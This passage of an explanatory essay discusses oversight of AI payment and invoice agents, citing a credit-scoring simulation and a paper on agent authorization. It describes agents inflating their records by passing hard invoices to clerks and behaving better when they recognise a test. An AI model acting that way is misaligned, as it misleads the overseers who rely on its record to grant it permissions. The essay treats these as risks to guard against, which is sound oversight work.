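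De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues found a similar problem in a simulation of 200 credit-scoring programs and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants, one of which had thin credit records. Every program passed its own check for equal treatment, but the gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. When monitoring software tracked the overall gap and restricted the programs driving it, the gap stayed at about 5 points. The programs followed simple formulas and the monitor measured the gap without error, so the result shows that such a failure is possible but not how common it is in real banks. A company with several payment agents should still set a limit on their combined losses as well as on each agent's.

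*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* warns that evidence-based promotion fails as a security control if the agent can manufacture the evidence. An agent can skew its record without intending to cheat. For example, an invoice agent that passes difficult invoices to clerks will build up a clean record on the easy ones. The company should choose the trial invoices at random and count every one the agent hands over. An agent that can recognise a test may also behave better in it than in real work, which is a harder problem that Shajari acknowledges but doesn't solve.

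People can also keep up the paperwork without the substance. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call this governance "theater" and recommend independent assessment and publishing negative results. A company can also run a drill in which someone from outside the team replaces the model in a test copy of the payment system without warning, then measures how long the agent keeps its permission to pay.
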